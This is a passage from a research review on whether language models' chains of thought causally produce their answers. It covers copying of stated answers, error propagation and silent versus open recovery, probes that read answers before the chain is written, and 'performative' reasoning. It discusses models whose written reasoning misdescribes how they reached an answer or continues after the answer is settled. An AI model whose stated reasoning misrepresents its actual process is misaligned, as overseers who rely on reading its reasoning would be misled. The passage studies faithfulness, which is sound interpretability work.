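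The position of the wrong answer matters, as it did for Liu's models. When Garcia moved it to a heading above the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it in only 2% of cases.

The 32B model got 94% of the problems right despite the wrong answer line, but only 30% from the question alone. On the 70 problems it could not solve from the question, it followed the wrong answer line just once, so it must have taken something useful from the steps. This could still be copying, though, if it took the answer from the last calculation instead of the answer line.

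Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, tested models with 32 to 671 billion parameters. They inserted sentences with a false answer into the chain, three for each time the true answer appeared, and accuracy did not change. Their abstract reports accuracy of 83.3% before and after, but their introduction reports 91.3%. The result rules out a model that picks the most frequent answer, but the test differs from putting one wrong answer at the end.

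### When the answer becomes available

If models mostly copy the stated answer, they might also have reached it before they started writing. Garcia tested this by having Qwen2.5-3B write its own solutions to 200 GSM8K problems and interrupting it after each step to ask for the final answer.

| Model | Question only | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Complete chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
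| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

After the first step, the 3B model could already answer 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7B model could answer 4.1% of its own. Garcia concludes that the models compute the answer while writing and rely on the stated answer only when they read a finished chain.

The figure of under 5% applies only to the first step. After three steps, the 3B model's accuracy was already about half its accuracy with the complete chain. The test may also underestimate early answers. In the earlier comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 90% on GSM8K with a chain and 20% without one, but in this test it scored only 49% and 1.5%. Something in the prompt or the scoring seems to have lowered both results.

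Even so, we would expect the score to rise as the chain grows if the steps contribute to the answer. The test is less useful on easy equations. Qwen2.5-7B can answer most of Kudo's two-step problems immediately, so it would also do well when interrupted early. That would show that it could already give the answer, but not that it had settled on the answer before writing.

### Immediate answers and free continuations

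Gemma-2-9B recovered from nearly all of Jia and Mu's altered steps on GSM8K, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B copied nearly every wrong final number that Liu gave it. The two tests gave the models different tasks, which may help explain why one result seems to show models ignoring their chains and the other seems to show models following them blindly. Jia and Mu deleted everything after the altered step and let the model continue, so it could redo the calculation in writing before it answered. Liu supplied a finished solution and required an immediate answer. Gemma-2-9B is also much larger than Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the 7B and 8B models that Liu tested resisted wrong numbers more often.

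Chen and colleagues directly compared the two ways of answering, using 30 problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics contest, with ten reasoning chains for each problem. In one setting the model could write freely after the chain, and in the other it had to complete "Thus, the answer is".

| Model | Chain supplied | Free to write | Immediate answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Complete | 78.0% | 78.0% |
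| OLMo-3.1-32B | None | 28.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Complete | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None | 46.3% | 0% |

Letting the model write freely before it answers makes almost no difference when it has a complete chain. If the chain is missing, the model can use that freedom to write its own reasoning. It can also write new steps when an experimenter damages the chain, so a correct answer after free writing doesn't show that the model could do without the original steps.

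Chen and colleagues therefore prefer immediate answers. Jia and Mu have the same worry but make the model continue its chain instead, arguing that a separate request for the answer would let it solve the problem again from the question. But the question is still available during the continuation, and in their own example of a correction, the model writes that the number in the problem is 3, not 7. Whether the model can solve the problem again depends mainly on how much it can write before answering.

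This also explains why the position of an error has opposite effects in the two kinds of test. In Jia and Mu's experiment, where the model had not yet written the final answer, late errors did less harm than early ones. In Garcia's experiment, late errors did nearly all the harm, because they damaged the number the model would otherwise copy.

Garcia presents his first experiment as a repeat of Lanham and colleagues' method and suggests that answer placement may have affected earlier conclusions. But in their test with inserted mistakes, the model wrote the rest of the chain itself after the mistake, so it had no old answer line to copy. His criticism does apply to tests that alter a chain and keep its ending, which are common.

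The two kinds of results are compatible, since a model may calculate while it writes and copy when it answers.

### Controls for copying

Garcia proposes three controls for studies that alter a chain. Experimenters should first confirm that accuracy is clearly higher with the chain than with the question alone. They should also record where the chain states the final answer, and alter early, middle and late steps separately, reporting all the results, including those that show no effect. He also recommends repeating the test with the answer line removed. If a different part of the chain then becomes the most sensitive, the first result probably reflected the answer's position.

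Garcia applied these controls to 60 synthetic problems whose chains do not end by restating the answer. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8B model from Microsoft, scored 80% with the original chains, about 70% when the middle or last third was altered, and 3.3% when the first third was altered. He counts this as support for his view that sensitivity follows the location of the answer. But the first third of these chains contains the quantities needed for the calculation, not its result, so the drop makes more sense if the model was calculating with those quantities.

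The controls can show that a test measured copying, but a test that passes them may still have measured it. As long as the last calculation states the result, the model can copy it from there. To prevent this, the experimenter has to remove the answer everywhere, as Liu did, or stop the chain before the answer first appears.

### Copying in the running example

Kudo's patching experiments already stop at that point. When the model has to produce the final answer to A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, it has this chain in front of it (without the step that restates A = 1 + B at the start):

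> B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A =

There is no 6 in the problem or in the chain so far. If the model copied the last number, it would write 5. Qwen2.5-7B solved every test problem with a full chain, so it cannot be completing the last step by copying. It either adds 1 and 5 or already has the 6 in its hidden states. Kudo's patching results support addition, since changing the hidden states at the problem's tokens had little effect on the answer.

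Copying can explain the step before. The model has to compute the 5 in "B = 5" from 2 + 3, but it can copy the 5 in "A = 1 + 5" from what it has just written, and the patches suggest that it does. Here copying is part of the computation. The result depends on the written 5 because the model copies it and then calculates with it, much as someone doing a long sum on paper copies a subtotal to the next line.

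To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could replace both written 5s with 7 and stop the chain after "A = 1 + 7, A =". A model that copies the last number will write 7, one that calculates with the altered number will write 8, and one that relies on the original problem will write 6. An 8 would be the clearest evidence of computation from the text, because it appears in neither the problem nor the chain. The tests that altered a carry in a multiplication, or both copies of 511 in a sum, produced answers of this kind.

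## Classifying errors step by step

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter put the error into the chain, but models also make their own errors. When a problem's intermediate values are known, the steps after such an error can show whether the model kept calculating with the wrong number or got the right value some other way.

### Two checks for each step

Classifying errors starts with splitting the chain into steps. In Kudo's format, one step copies an equation ("B = 2 + C"), another puts a number into it ("B = 2 + 3"), and a third gives the result ("B = 5"). All three need checking, because a model can miscopy a digit as well as add wrongly.

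Each step's result is then computed twice, first from the numbers in the step itself, whether or not they are right, and then from the original problem, ignoring the chain. Comparing the written value with both computed values gives four classes.

| | Written value matches the problem | Written value does not match the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It follows from the numbers the step uses | Correct | Propagated error |
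| It does not follow from them | Recovery | Local error |

A short chain such as "B = 6, A = 7" doesn't show which numbers the model used to compute A, so the experimenter has to assume it used the latest written value of B.

Explicit corrections need a separate note. If a chain gives a wrong value for C and then continues "wait, C is 3, so B = 5", the 5 follows from the revised value and matches the problem. It counts as correct in the table, but it is also a recovery, because the model reached it despite an earlier error.

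Errors can also cancel. Suppose C should be 3 but the model writes 4, then miscopies B = 2 + C as B = 1 + C. It gets B = 5, which is correct, and everything that follows is correct too. B passes both checks on the result, and only the check on the copied equation reveals the miscopying. Multiplying by zero can cancel an earlier error without a second mistake. Kudo's problems rule out this second case because each equation adds or subtracts at most one variable, so a wrong value always changes the next one.

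### One wrong step, two continuations

The correct values for the problem C = 1 + 2, B = 2 + C, A = 1 + B are 3, 5 and 6. The two chains below begin with the same mistake.

| Variable | Correct value | First chain | Class | Second chain | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 3 | 4 | Local error | 4 | Local error |
| B | 5 | 6 | Propagated error | 6 | Propagated error |
| A | 6 | 7 | Propagated error | 6 | Recovery |

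In the first chain, the model appears to read each number from the text and calculate with it. Two of the chain's three calculations are right, but grading only the final answer would count the whole chain as a failure.

An error like this is still weaker evidence that later steps depend on the written text than an altered chain would be. If the model made the mistake itself, the 4 may have been in its hidden states before it appeared in the text, and the later steps could have used that internal 4. Changing a written digit creates a mismatch between the text and the earlier hidden states, which a natural error usually doesn't.

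In the second chain, A = 6 doesn't follow from B = 6. The model may have worked out A from the original problem, or had the answer before it began. Either would mean that the written B did not determine A. But the model may simply have repeated the 6 it had just written, as Liu's small models did with final numbers, or tried to add 1 to the 6 and made a second error that cancelled the first. Because the values are single digits, even a random digit would be right one time in ten.

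Choosing different numbers separates most of these explanations. If the last equation is A = 2 + B, the correct answer is 7. After the same two errors, a model that calculates from the text will write 8, or 7 or 9 if it slips by one, and a model that repeats the last number will write 6. A single chain can't show which explanation is right, but if 7 is much more common than 9 across many such problems, small slips are unlikely to explain the recoveries.

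### The origin of the scheme

This classification comes from Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*. They drew each problem as a graph in which every value is a node, with arrows from the values needed to compute it. They then compared the correct graph with the one in the model's written solution. They call a recovery a "restoration error" because the value is right but the written calculation doesn't support it.

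Their categories differ slightly from the ones above. They call an error local only if all the step's inputs are correct, so a step with a wrong input, wrong arithmetic and a wrong result fits none of their error types, but counts as a local error here. They also count a value as fully correct only if everything leading up to it is correct.

The models were GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the tasks were multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. The results are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, while several of the models that Baherwani and colleagues tested multiply four-digit numbers almost perfectly without writing any steps.

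Dziri and colleagues analyzed the individual steps of GPT-4, prompted with worked examples, and GPT-3, fine-tuned on worked solutions. Nearly all values at the start of the graph were fully correct, but the share fell sharply towards zero deeper in the graph. Propagated errors usually outnumbered local ones. The researchers concluded that the models could do single steps, perhaps from memory, but failed to combine them.

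Recoveries were common in the logic puzzles and the list problems. They were rare in multiplication, but on four-digit by two-digit problems, a size the model had not seen in training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one error in the written work. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised many question-answer pairs from its original training data. If so, the written steps did little to produce those answers. The 82.3% covers only correct answers, so it leaves out every chain in which an error led to a wrong answer. Their method also marks any value missing from the correct graph as wrong, so it may count some harmless extra steps as errors.

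### What final accuracy hides

Suppose a model does each step correctly with probability 0.98, makes its errors independently, and never recovers from one. The probability that it completes 20 steps without an error is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about a third of its final answers to 20-step problems are wrong.

The same model gets about 81% of its written values right. This figure lies between the other two because a wrong value makes all later ones wrong. On average, a chain contains 0.4 local errors and 3.3 propagated ones, a ratio of about one to eight. So we would expect propagated errors to outnumber local errors even in a model with no special difficulty combining steps. The fact that they do so in Dziri's results is therefore weak evidence of such a difficulty.

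Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps. If p is the accuracy per step, the model's chance of an error-free chain drops to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. That chance falls below one half at step 35 with 98% accuracy per step, and at step 69 with 99%. A gain of one percentage point, which would be hard to notice on a test of single steps, doubles the length of chain the model can manage.

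Dziri and colleagues consider a model that can recover from errors. At each step, it goes wrong with probability e or, if its current value is already wrong, gets back to the right one with probability at most c. If the recovery probability is exactly c, accuracy in long chains levels off at c/(c + e) instead of falling to zero. They assume that c is very small because they treat recovery as luck, but a model that checks its work could have a much larger c.

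Two different models can therefore have nearly the same final accuracy. A model that makes errors in 2% of steps and never recovers gets 67% of 20-step problems right. A model that makes errors in 5% of steps, but has a 10% chance of recovering at each step after an error, gets 68% right. Only classifying the individual steps shows that the first model always continues from what it has written, while the second sometimes departs from it.

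### Earlier errors make later errors more likely

The formula assumes that a mistake doesn't change the chance of further mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models keep a running total over many turns of a conversation. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word in it a number between -99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The task required no planning, and in the main experiments the model wrote only the new total.

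They used the first of the two checks above, scoring each turn by whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would have had no errors by then.

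The accuracy of individual turns may have been falling because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length had some effect. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 lost almost no accuracy when the history was long but correct, yet they still got worse as the share of errors rose.

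In ordinary chains, errors could be more common after earlier errors because some problems are harder. Sinha and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the artificial history, so the written errors must have caused the drop in accuracy. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues observed that the reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. If the models added up the numbers again from the beginning, they avoided the effect by not using the written totals, and the result doesn't show what happens when a reasoning model builds on a wrong total.

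Later work suggests that reasoning models are affected too. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of these models on problems that came with one or two wrong solutions by other models. They prompted each model to check these drafts before writing its own solution. One task was the Game of 24, in which the solver must make 24 from four given numbers using the four basic operations. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by each of five of these models, out of 653 selected to be reasonably hard.

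| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 32.9 | 23.3 |

The new solutions also resembled the wrong drafts. Each solution to the puzzle can be drawn as a tree of operations, and Cheng and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one, even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong.

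The strongest models were affected less. On four small sets of competition problems, the effect of one wrong draft on GPT-5's accuracy ranged from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 6. These experiments also used complete failed attempts, whereas Sinha and colleagues used only totals. Perhaps long reasoning protects a model better against a wrong number than against a wrong line of thought. Cheng and colleagues think that failed branches within a single long chain may have a similar effect to wrong drafts, but they did not test this.

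A model's usual success on a question may not protect it much from the effect of its earlier mistakes either. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often Gemma 2 9B solved each of 50 science questions with and without its earlier mistakes in the conversation. The correlation between the two rates was 0.30 with two mistakes and about zero with ten, so after ten mistakes the model no longer tended to do better on the questions it normally did well on.

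A single local error rate can therefore mislead. An experimenter should calculate one rate for steps that follow only correct steps and another for steps that come after an error. If the second is higher, the earlier text affects both which numbers the model uses and how well it calculates with them.

### Right values behind wrong steps

A model may make a local error in the text even though it computed the right value. Kudo and colleagues examined problems that Llama3.2-3B, the weakest of their nine models, got wrong. In one, the model wrote 0 for B instead of 4, although the linear probe for B had decoded a 4 from the hidden states at an earlier token. They report that this happened often and suggest that the model may confuse computed digits with digits from the problem because it stores them in similar ways, but leave the cause open.

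They give no rate, which readers would need to interpret the examples. The probe picks one of ten digits at every layer and token, so it will sometimes pick the right one by chance. A fair comparison would count how often some other digit, neither the correct one nor the one the model wrote, appears in the same region.

In their overall results for these two-step problems, Llama3.2-3B wrote a fully correct chain in 93.15% of cases, and the best single probe for B was right in 95.4%. So the probe must have read B correctly in at least about 2.2% of the test problems despite an error in the chain, or roughly a third of the chains with errors. But in some of those chains the model may have written B correctly and made its error at A, and the best probe may use a token after the wrong digit. The best probe for A was right in 93.2% of cases, so there is no sign that it could read the answer where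 the model failed to write it.

Errors build up in the three-step problems, most of which the model got wrong. The model has to find C, then B, then A, and the best probe accuracies were 71.7% for C, 47.4% for B and 43.7% for A. A wrong C that carries over into B and A would produce this decline.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied wrong answers more systematically in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes the result. The probes predicted the first digit of the result, where this model makes most of its errors. Half of the 800 sums were ones the model got wrong.

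In the last few layers, the best probes predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy. Other probes, trained on the same states to predict the correct digit, were more than 90% accurate. Since the model got half of the sums wrong, its states must often have contained information about the correct digit when it wrote a different one.

Sun and colleagues found that a small neural network could read the digits of the two numbers at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes could not find the correct result until much later layers. This suggests that the model had done some of the work by then, contrary to the possible objection that the probes did the addition themselves. Their cautious interpretation is that the hidden state contains partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the probe extracts better than the model's own output stage does.

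They then trained detectors to predict whether the model's first digit would be wrong. Most were right over 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also had the model solve addition-only word problems from GSM8K and write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on these steps were right 80% to 90% of the time, and detectors trained only on plain sums still reached about 85% on the same steps. The signs of an error therefore seem much the same within a chain as in an isolated sum.

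These detectors check a sum against the two numbers before the equals sign, so they look for local errors. If one of those numbers is wrong because of an earlier mistake but the model adds correctly, the detector would probably classify the step as correct. Finding propagated errors would require tracing each number back to the problem.

### Correcting an error after finding it

Sun and colleagues used a detector to flag steps that might be wrong. After a flagged step, a program inserted a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. Out of 685 steps, the detector flagged 200, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right.

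With the most successful wording, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. With a more forceful message, it corrected 16 and made one correct step wrong. So the detector was right about 89% of the steps it flagged, but pointing out the error rarely helped. Most of these errors don't seem to be random slips, since a second attempt would usually fix a random slip. The detector probably also missed many errors, since about half of the steps in the data were wrong and the detector had learned to look only at the first digit.

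Larger models correct more of their written errors, sometimes without mentioning them. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered one number in correct solutions to school word problems and let GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continue. They checked by hand that each altered number would lead to a wrong answer if the model used it. They call a recovery faithful if the model points out the error and unfaithful if it continues with the right value without doing so. They use "faithful" to mean that the text gives a valid argument for the answer, so "open" and "silent" are clearer names here.

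All three models recovered more often when the number was too high by 101 than when it was too high by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 recovered openly more often and silently less often. In Claude 3 Opus, silent recoveries rose a lot and open ones fell slightly. In Llama 3, both kinds rose, mostly the silent kind. Random typing errors earlier in the text also led to more recoveries in all three models, and again these were more often open in GPT-4 and silent in the other two.

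Jia and Mu found that error size had almost no effect in Gemma-2-9B, but none of the errors they introduced was as obvious as 101 extra apples in a problem about only a few.

GPT-4 also recovered more easily when the text contained the right value. Yee and colleagues compared three kinds of change:

- a wrong copy of a number that had appeared correctly before
- a wrong result where a calculation first gives it
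- the same wrong result at two places in the chain

Recoveries were most common for wrong copies and least common for repeated errors, and the differences were larger for open recoveries than for silent ones. This pattern fits Kang and colleagues' later finding that GPT-OSS-20B always followed an altered number once they had changed both copies of it.

Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce open and silent recovery. Their GPT-4 evidence also fits a simpler account, in which one process detects errors and the model is more likely to comment on conspicuous ones. Under either account, an open correction shows that the wrong step affected what the model wrote next, but we can't tell whether it did in a silent recovery.

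An error can still influence a model's answer even after the model has explicitly corrected it. Cheng and colleagues found that when the Nemotron models had correctly judged a draft to be wrong, they did about as well as they did without a draft, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. Its accuracy also fell from round to round when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, but improved with a majority vote among independent solutions.

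### How the labels decide the result

Distinguishing open from silent recovery requires judgement. Suppose a chain contains the altered step "B = 7" and continues "2 + 3 = 5, so A = 1 + 5". The continuation contains the right sum but no statement that the earlier step was wrong. One reader may call this a correction, and another may say that the continuation just doesn't use the altered value.

Jia and Mu measured how much the classification depends on the definitions used. They had a language model label each continuation as ignoring the error, correcting it or following it. By their standard labels, Gemma ignored 94.5% of the errors on GSM8K and openly corrected 1.6%. They then took 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error, drawn from all their tasks, and had the labelling model judge them again under four sets of instructions. The share labelled as ignoring the error ranged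 from 4.0% with a narrow definition of ignoring to 89.2% with a narrow definition of correcting.

The number of continuations that followed the error necessarily stayed the same under all four sets of instructions, because the labelling model did not judge those continuations again. Better evidence comes from two people who independently labelled 500 continuations. They disagreed on 13, but never on whether the model had followed the error. Their agreed labels matched the published ones in 96.2% of cases on whether the model had followed the error, but in only 76.0% when ignoring and correcting counted as separate labels. Most of the mismatches were continuations that the labelling model had called corrections and both people read as ignoring the error. Labels produced with the narrow definition of correcting were closest to human judgement, with 84% agreement, compared with 63% for the original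 instructions.

Even the label for following an error is less reliable than this suggests. Jia and Mu first sorted the continuations with a simple rule, which looked for words such as "wait" and "actually", for the original number, and for a wrong final answer. Gemma followed the error in 43.0% of all continuations under that rule, but in 27.8% under the labelling model. In one group of BIG-Bench Hard continuations that the rule had counted as following the error, the two people judged that 40% had ignored it. Jia and Mu say that this affects the rates within BIG-Bench Hard but not the overall rise with difficulty.

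Their central result, that models follow more errors on harder tasks, doesn't depend on how one separates ignoring an error from correcting it. Their description of chains on easy tasks as decorative depends on this much more, as does their tentative finding that training for reasoning makes a model more likely to correct errors openly. They report that finding only for the original instructions.

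For simple equations, a program can apply both checks to every step, and only telling open recoveries from silent ones requires judgement. Yee and colleagues could not get a language model to do this accurately, so they labelled all their continuations by hand. For word problems, a program can still check the arithmetic in each step, but because there is often more than one way to reach the answer, a person may have to decide whether an unexpected value is an error.

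## What the arithmetic results allow a reader to conclude about other chains

Kudo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B had not derived the answer to a short sum before it began writing, although it could solve most such sums immediately. Most chains that people read are about other things, such as exam questions, plans or decisions. But on some of these tasks, the answer can be read from the model's hidden states before it writes its first step.

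### Answers that are readable before the chain

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) expanded experiments that Kyle Cox published in 2025. They tested five Gemma and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to decide whether a statement contains an anachronism, whether some behaviour is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

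For each task, they averaged the hidden states at the last token before the chain, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". They used the difference between the two averages as a probe, scoring 500 new questions by how closely the hidden state pointed in that direction. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a question with the final answer "yes" scores higher than one with the final answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

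The table averages their published figures over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy gained by writing a chain | AUC before the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Social behaviour | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models mostly compute the answer before the chain on tasks where a chain helps little, and during the chain on logical deduction. The first and last rows fit this conclusion well. The sports results fit it less well, because chains helped about as much on sports as on logical deduction, but the answer was much easier to predict on sports.

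A low AUC may also result from randomness in the model's answers. Gemma 2 2B scored 62% on logical deduction with or without a chain, so many of its answers were probably close to random guesses, and the experimenters sampled its text with some randomness. A probe cannot predict a random choice, whether or not the model computes anything while it writes. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from a chain on this task, rising from 65% to 90%, yet its probe was the best of the five (0.878). If the model had computed its answers entirely through the chain, we would expect its probe to be among the worst.

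The probes may also have detected something less specific than an answer. Cox and colleagues think the probes detected general concepts such as "impossible", which are enough to settle a yes-or-no question. No general concept distinguishes 6 from 7 as the answer to a sum, so high probe scores on sports questions don't cast much doubt on Kudo and colleagues' finding that the model has not derived the answer to a short sum before the chain.

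Adding the direction to the hidden states while the model was writing changed more answers than adding random directions of the same length. Sometimes the model invented a premise that supported the new answer, for instance that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it wrote true premises and then gave an answer that did not follow from them.

An answer that contradicts its own chain suggests that the model reached it without using the written reasoning. However, the experimenters added the steering direction at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer, so they may only have pushed the model towards one answer at the end. They acknowledge this and make no claim about where the effect arises. When they repeated the experiment on a model trained to reason at length, steering rarely changed its answers.

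They also replaced the chain with three dots, which changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. As with arithmetic, the models followed text that they did not need. A chain that argued for the wrong answer changed more than half of every model's answers about anachronisms, although chains helped little on that task.

### Internal answers on easy and hard questions

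These models wrote short chains in a style copied from worked examples. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which reason at length before they answer. The questions all had four options. The easier ones came from a corrected version of MMLU, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

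At many points in each chain, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

- a probe read the hidden states up to that point
- the model itself had to answer at once
- another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the first model had settled on, or abstained

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start of the chain, well before a reader of the text could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. They measure this by the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and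 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much smaller.

This measure compares rates of increase, so it would also be zero if the reader stayed behind the probe by a constant amount. The reader is also at a disadvantage, because the probe always picks an option while the reader can abstain. Some of the gap may therefore come from these abstentions rather than from the answer being hard to read from the chain.

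Model size had a similar effect to difficulty. On MMLU, the probe for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost immediately. The probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the chain. A question that requires computation in a small model can therefore require little more than recall in a large one.

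A model's early internal answer can change later in the chain. On one question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in a wrong option. DeepSeek-R1 later noted a difference between two Python versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. If the experimenters had looked only at the earlier point, they might have called the later steps performative. A model can use such steps to check its answer, and they matter when the check finds an error.

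Boppana and colleagues also counted steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in chains where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. This suggests that expressions of doubt often reflect real uncertainty, but the difference is smaller than they imply in their abstract, where they write that such steps occur "almost exclusively" when the internal answer shifts a lot.

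According to Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a web summary of the paper, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. So even on hard questions, about a third of the text came after the model had enough information to answer.

A linear probe that read one token at a time was right in only 32% of cases on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A probe that combined information from many tokens averaged 88%. An answer can therefore be spread over several tokens, where a single-token probe misses it. Kudo and colleagues looked for early answers to their sums with probes that read single hidden states, so they could have missed an answer stored this way. Their finding that the model had not derived the answer before it began writing would be stronger if a probe that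 combined tokens had also failed to find one. Shalev Merin's experiment partly addresses this by replacing the states at five tokens together, but only for immediate answers.

### Cutting chains short in eleven languages

The hard questions in these studies differ from the easy ones in subject as well as difficulty. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison with the arithmetic problems because it uses mathematics throughout. The researchers tested three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs on 250 school word problems from GSM8K and on problems from the AIME mathematics contest, all in 11 languages. After the models had written full chains, the researchers kept the first 10% of each chain's sentences, then 20%, and so on (in steps of 5% for AIME). Each time, they closed the reasoning section and asked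 for the numerical answer.

They also checked whether the right number already appeared in the visible text. To calculate their "latent reasoning score", they multiplied the accuracy at each cut by the share of right answers that did not already appear in that text, then averaged the results over all cuts. The last column below divides this score by the average accuracy.

| Model | Problems | Language | Average accuracy | Latent reasoning score | Share of accuracy |
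| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | School | English | 0.52 | 0.38 | 73% |
| 7B | School | Swahili | 0.10 | 0.08 | 80% |
| 32B | School | English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| 32B | School | Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |
| 7B | Contest | English | 0.10 | 0.03 | 30% |
| 32B | Contest | English | 0.18 | 0.06 | 33% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models reason internally much more in languages with plenty of training text, and hardly at all on the contest problems. The last column supports the conclusion about contest problems but not the one about languages. In Swahili, the models get fewer problems right at every stage, but when they are right, the number is missing from the visible text about as often as in English. On contest problems, two thirds of the right answers come after the number has appeared.

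Their own results don't support what they also claim, that the chain mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. With no reasoning visible, the 32B model solved only about 20% of the school problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese, and its accuracy rose steadily as more of the reasoning became visible. Garcia found a similar rise from a lower starting accuracy.

The latent reasoning score can also include answers that the model did not compute in advance. Suppose the chain in the running example stops after "A = 1 + 5" and the model then answers 6. This counts as internal reasoning because the 6 has not yet appeared, but the model may have taken the 5 from the text and done a single addition. Only the cut at zero rules this out, because there the model sees none of the chain.

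Right answers at the zero cut may come from memory, since the problems are public. To check, the experimenters took the problems that a model had solved at the zero cut in at least one of ten attempts and changed one number in each. In English, models still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on between 27% and 32% of the changed problems. About a tenth of the edits had left the answer unchanged, so the share of memorised answers is probably somewhat lower. But a low rate doesn't prove that the model calculated the rest, because a model that guessed would also rarely repeat the old number.

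Training can also make the answer appear earlier in the text. Nemotron-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 0.88 accuracy on the English school problems but had a latent reasoning score of only 0.11. It often wrote the right number within the first fifth of its chain and then continued at length. A reader of such a chain would be wrong to assume that every sentence after the answer helped produce it.

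### A written value and the method behind it

Even when a model computes during its chain, it may describe the computation wrongly. Suppose a model works out 36 + 59 − 20 by writing "36 + 59 = 95, 95 − 20 = 75". As in Anthropic's example, it may have reached 95 by parallel internal paths and still describe carrying the 1.

The model can use the written 95 in the subtraction regardless of how it computed the sum. If an experimenter changed the 95 to 97 and the model continued with "97 − 20 = 77", the model would be relying on the written sum. If the model had also explained that it carried the 1, that explanation could be false, and the experimenter could probably delete it without changing the 75. If the explanation were false, the chain would still correctly list the values the model used but would misdescribe how it computed one of them.

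Anthropic's researchers asked for the method after the model had given the sum, so the model could not have used that explanation to compute it. If the model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering 95, it can use that carry, as the fine-tuned multiplication model often did. Experimenters could test whether it does by changing the carry to 2. A model that follows the written method would then answer 105.

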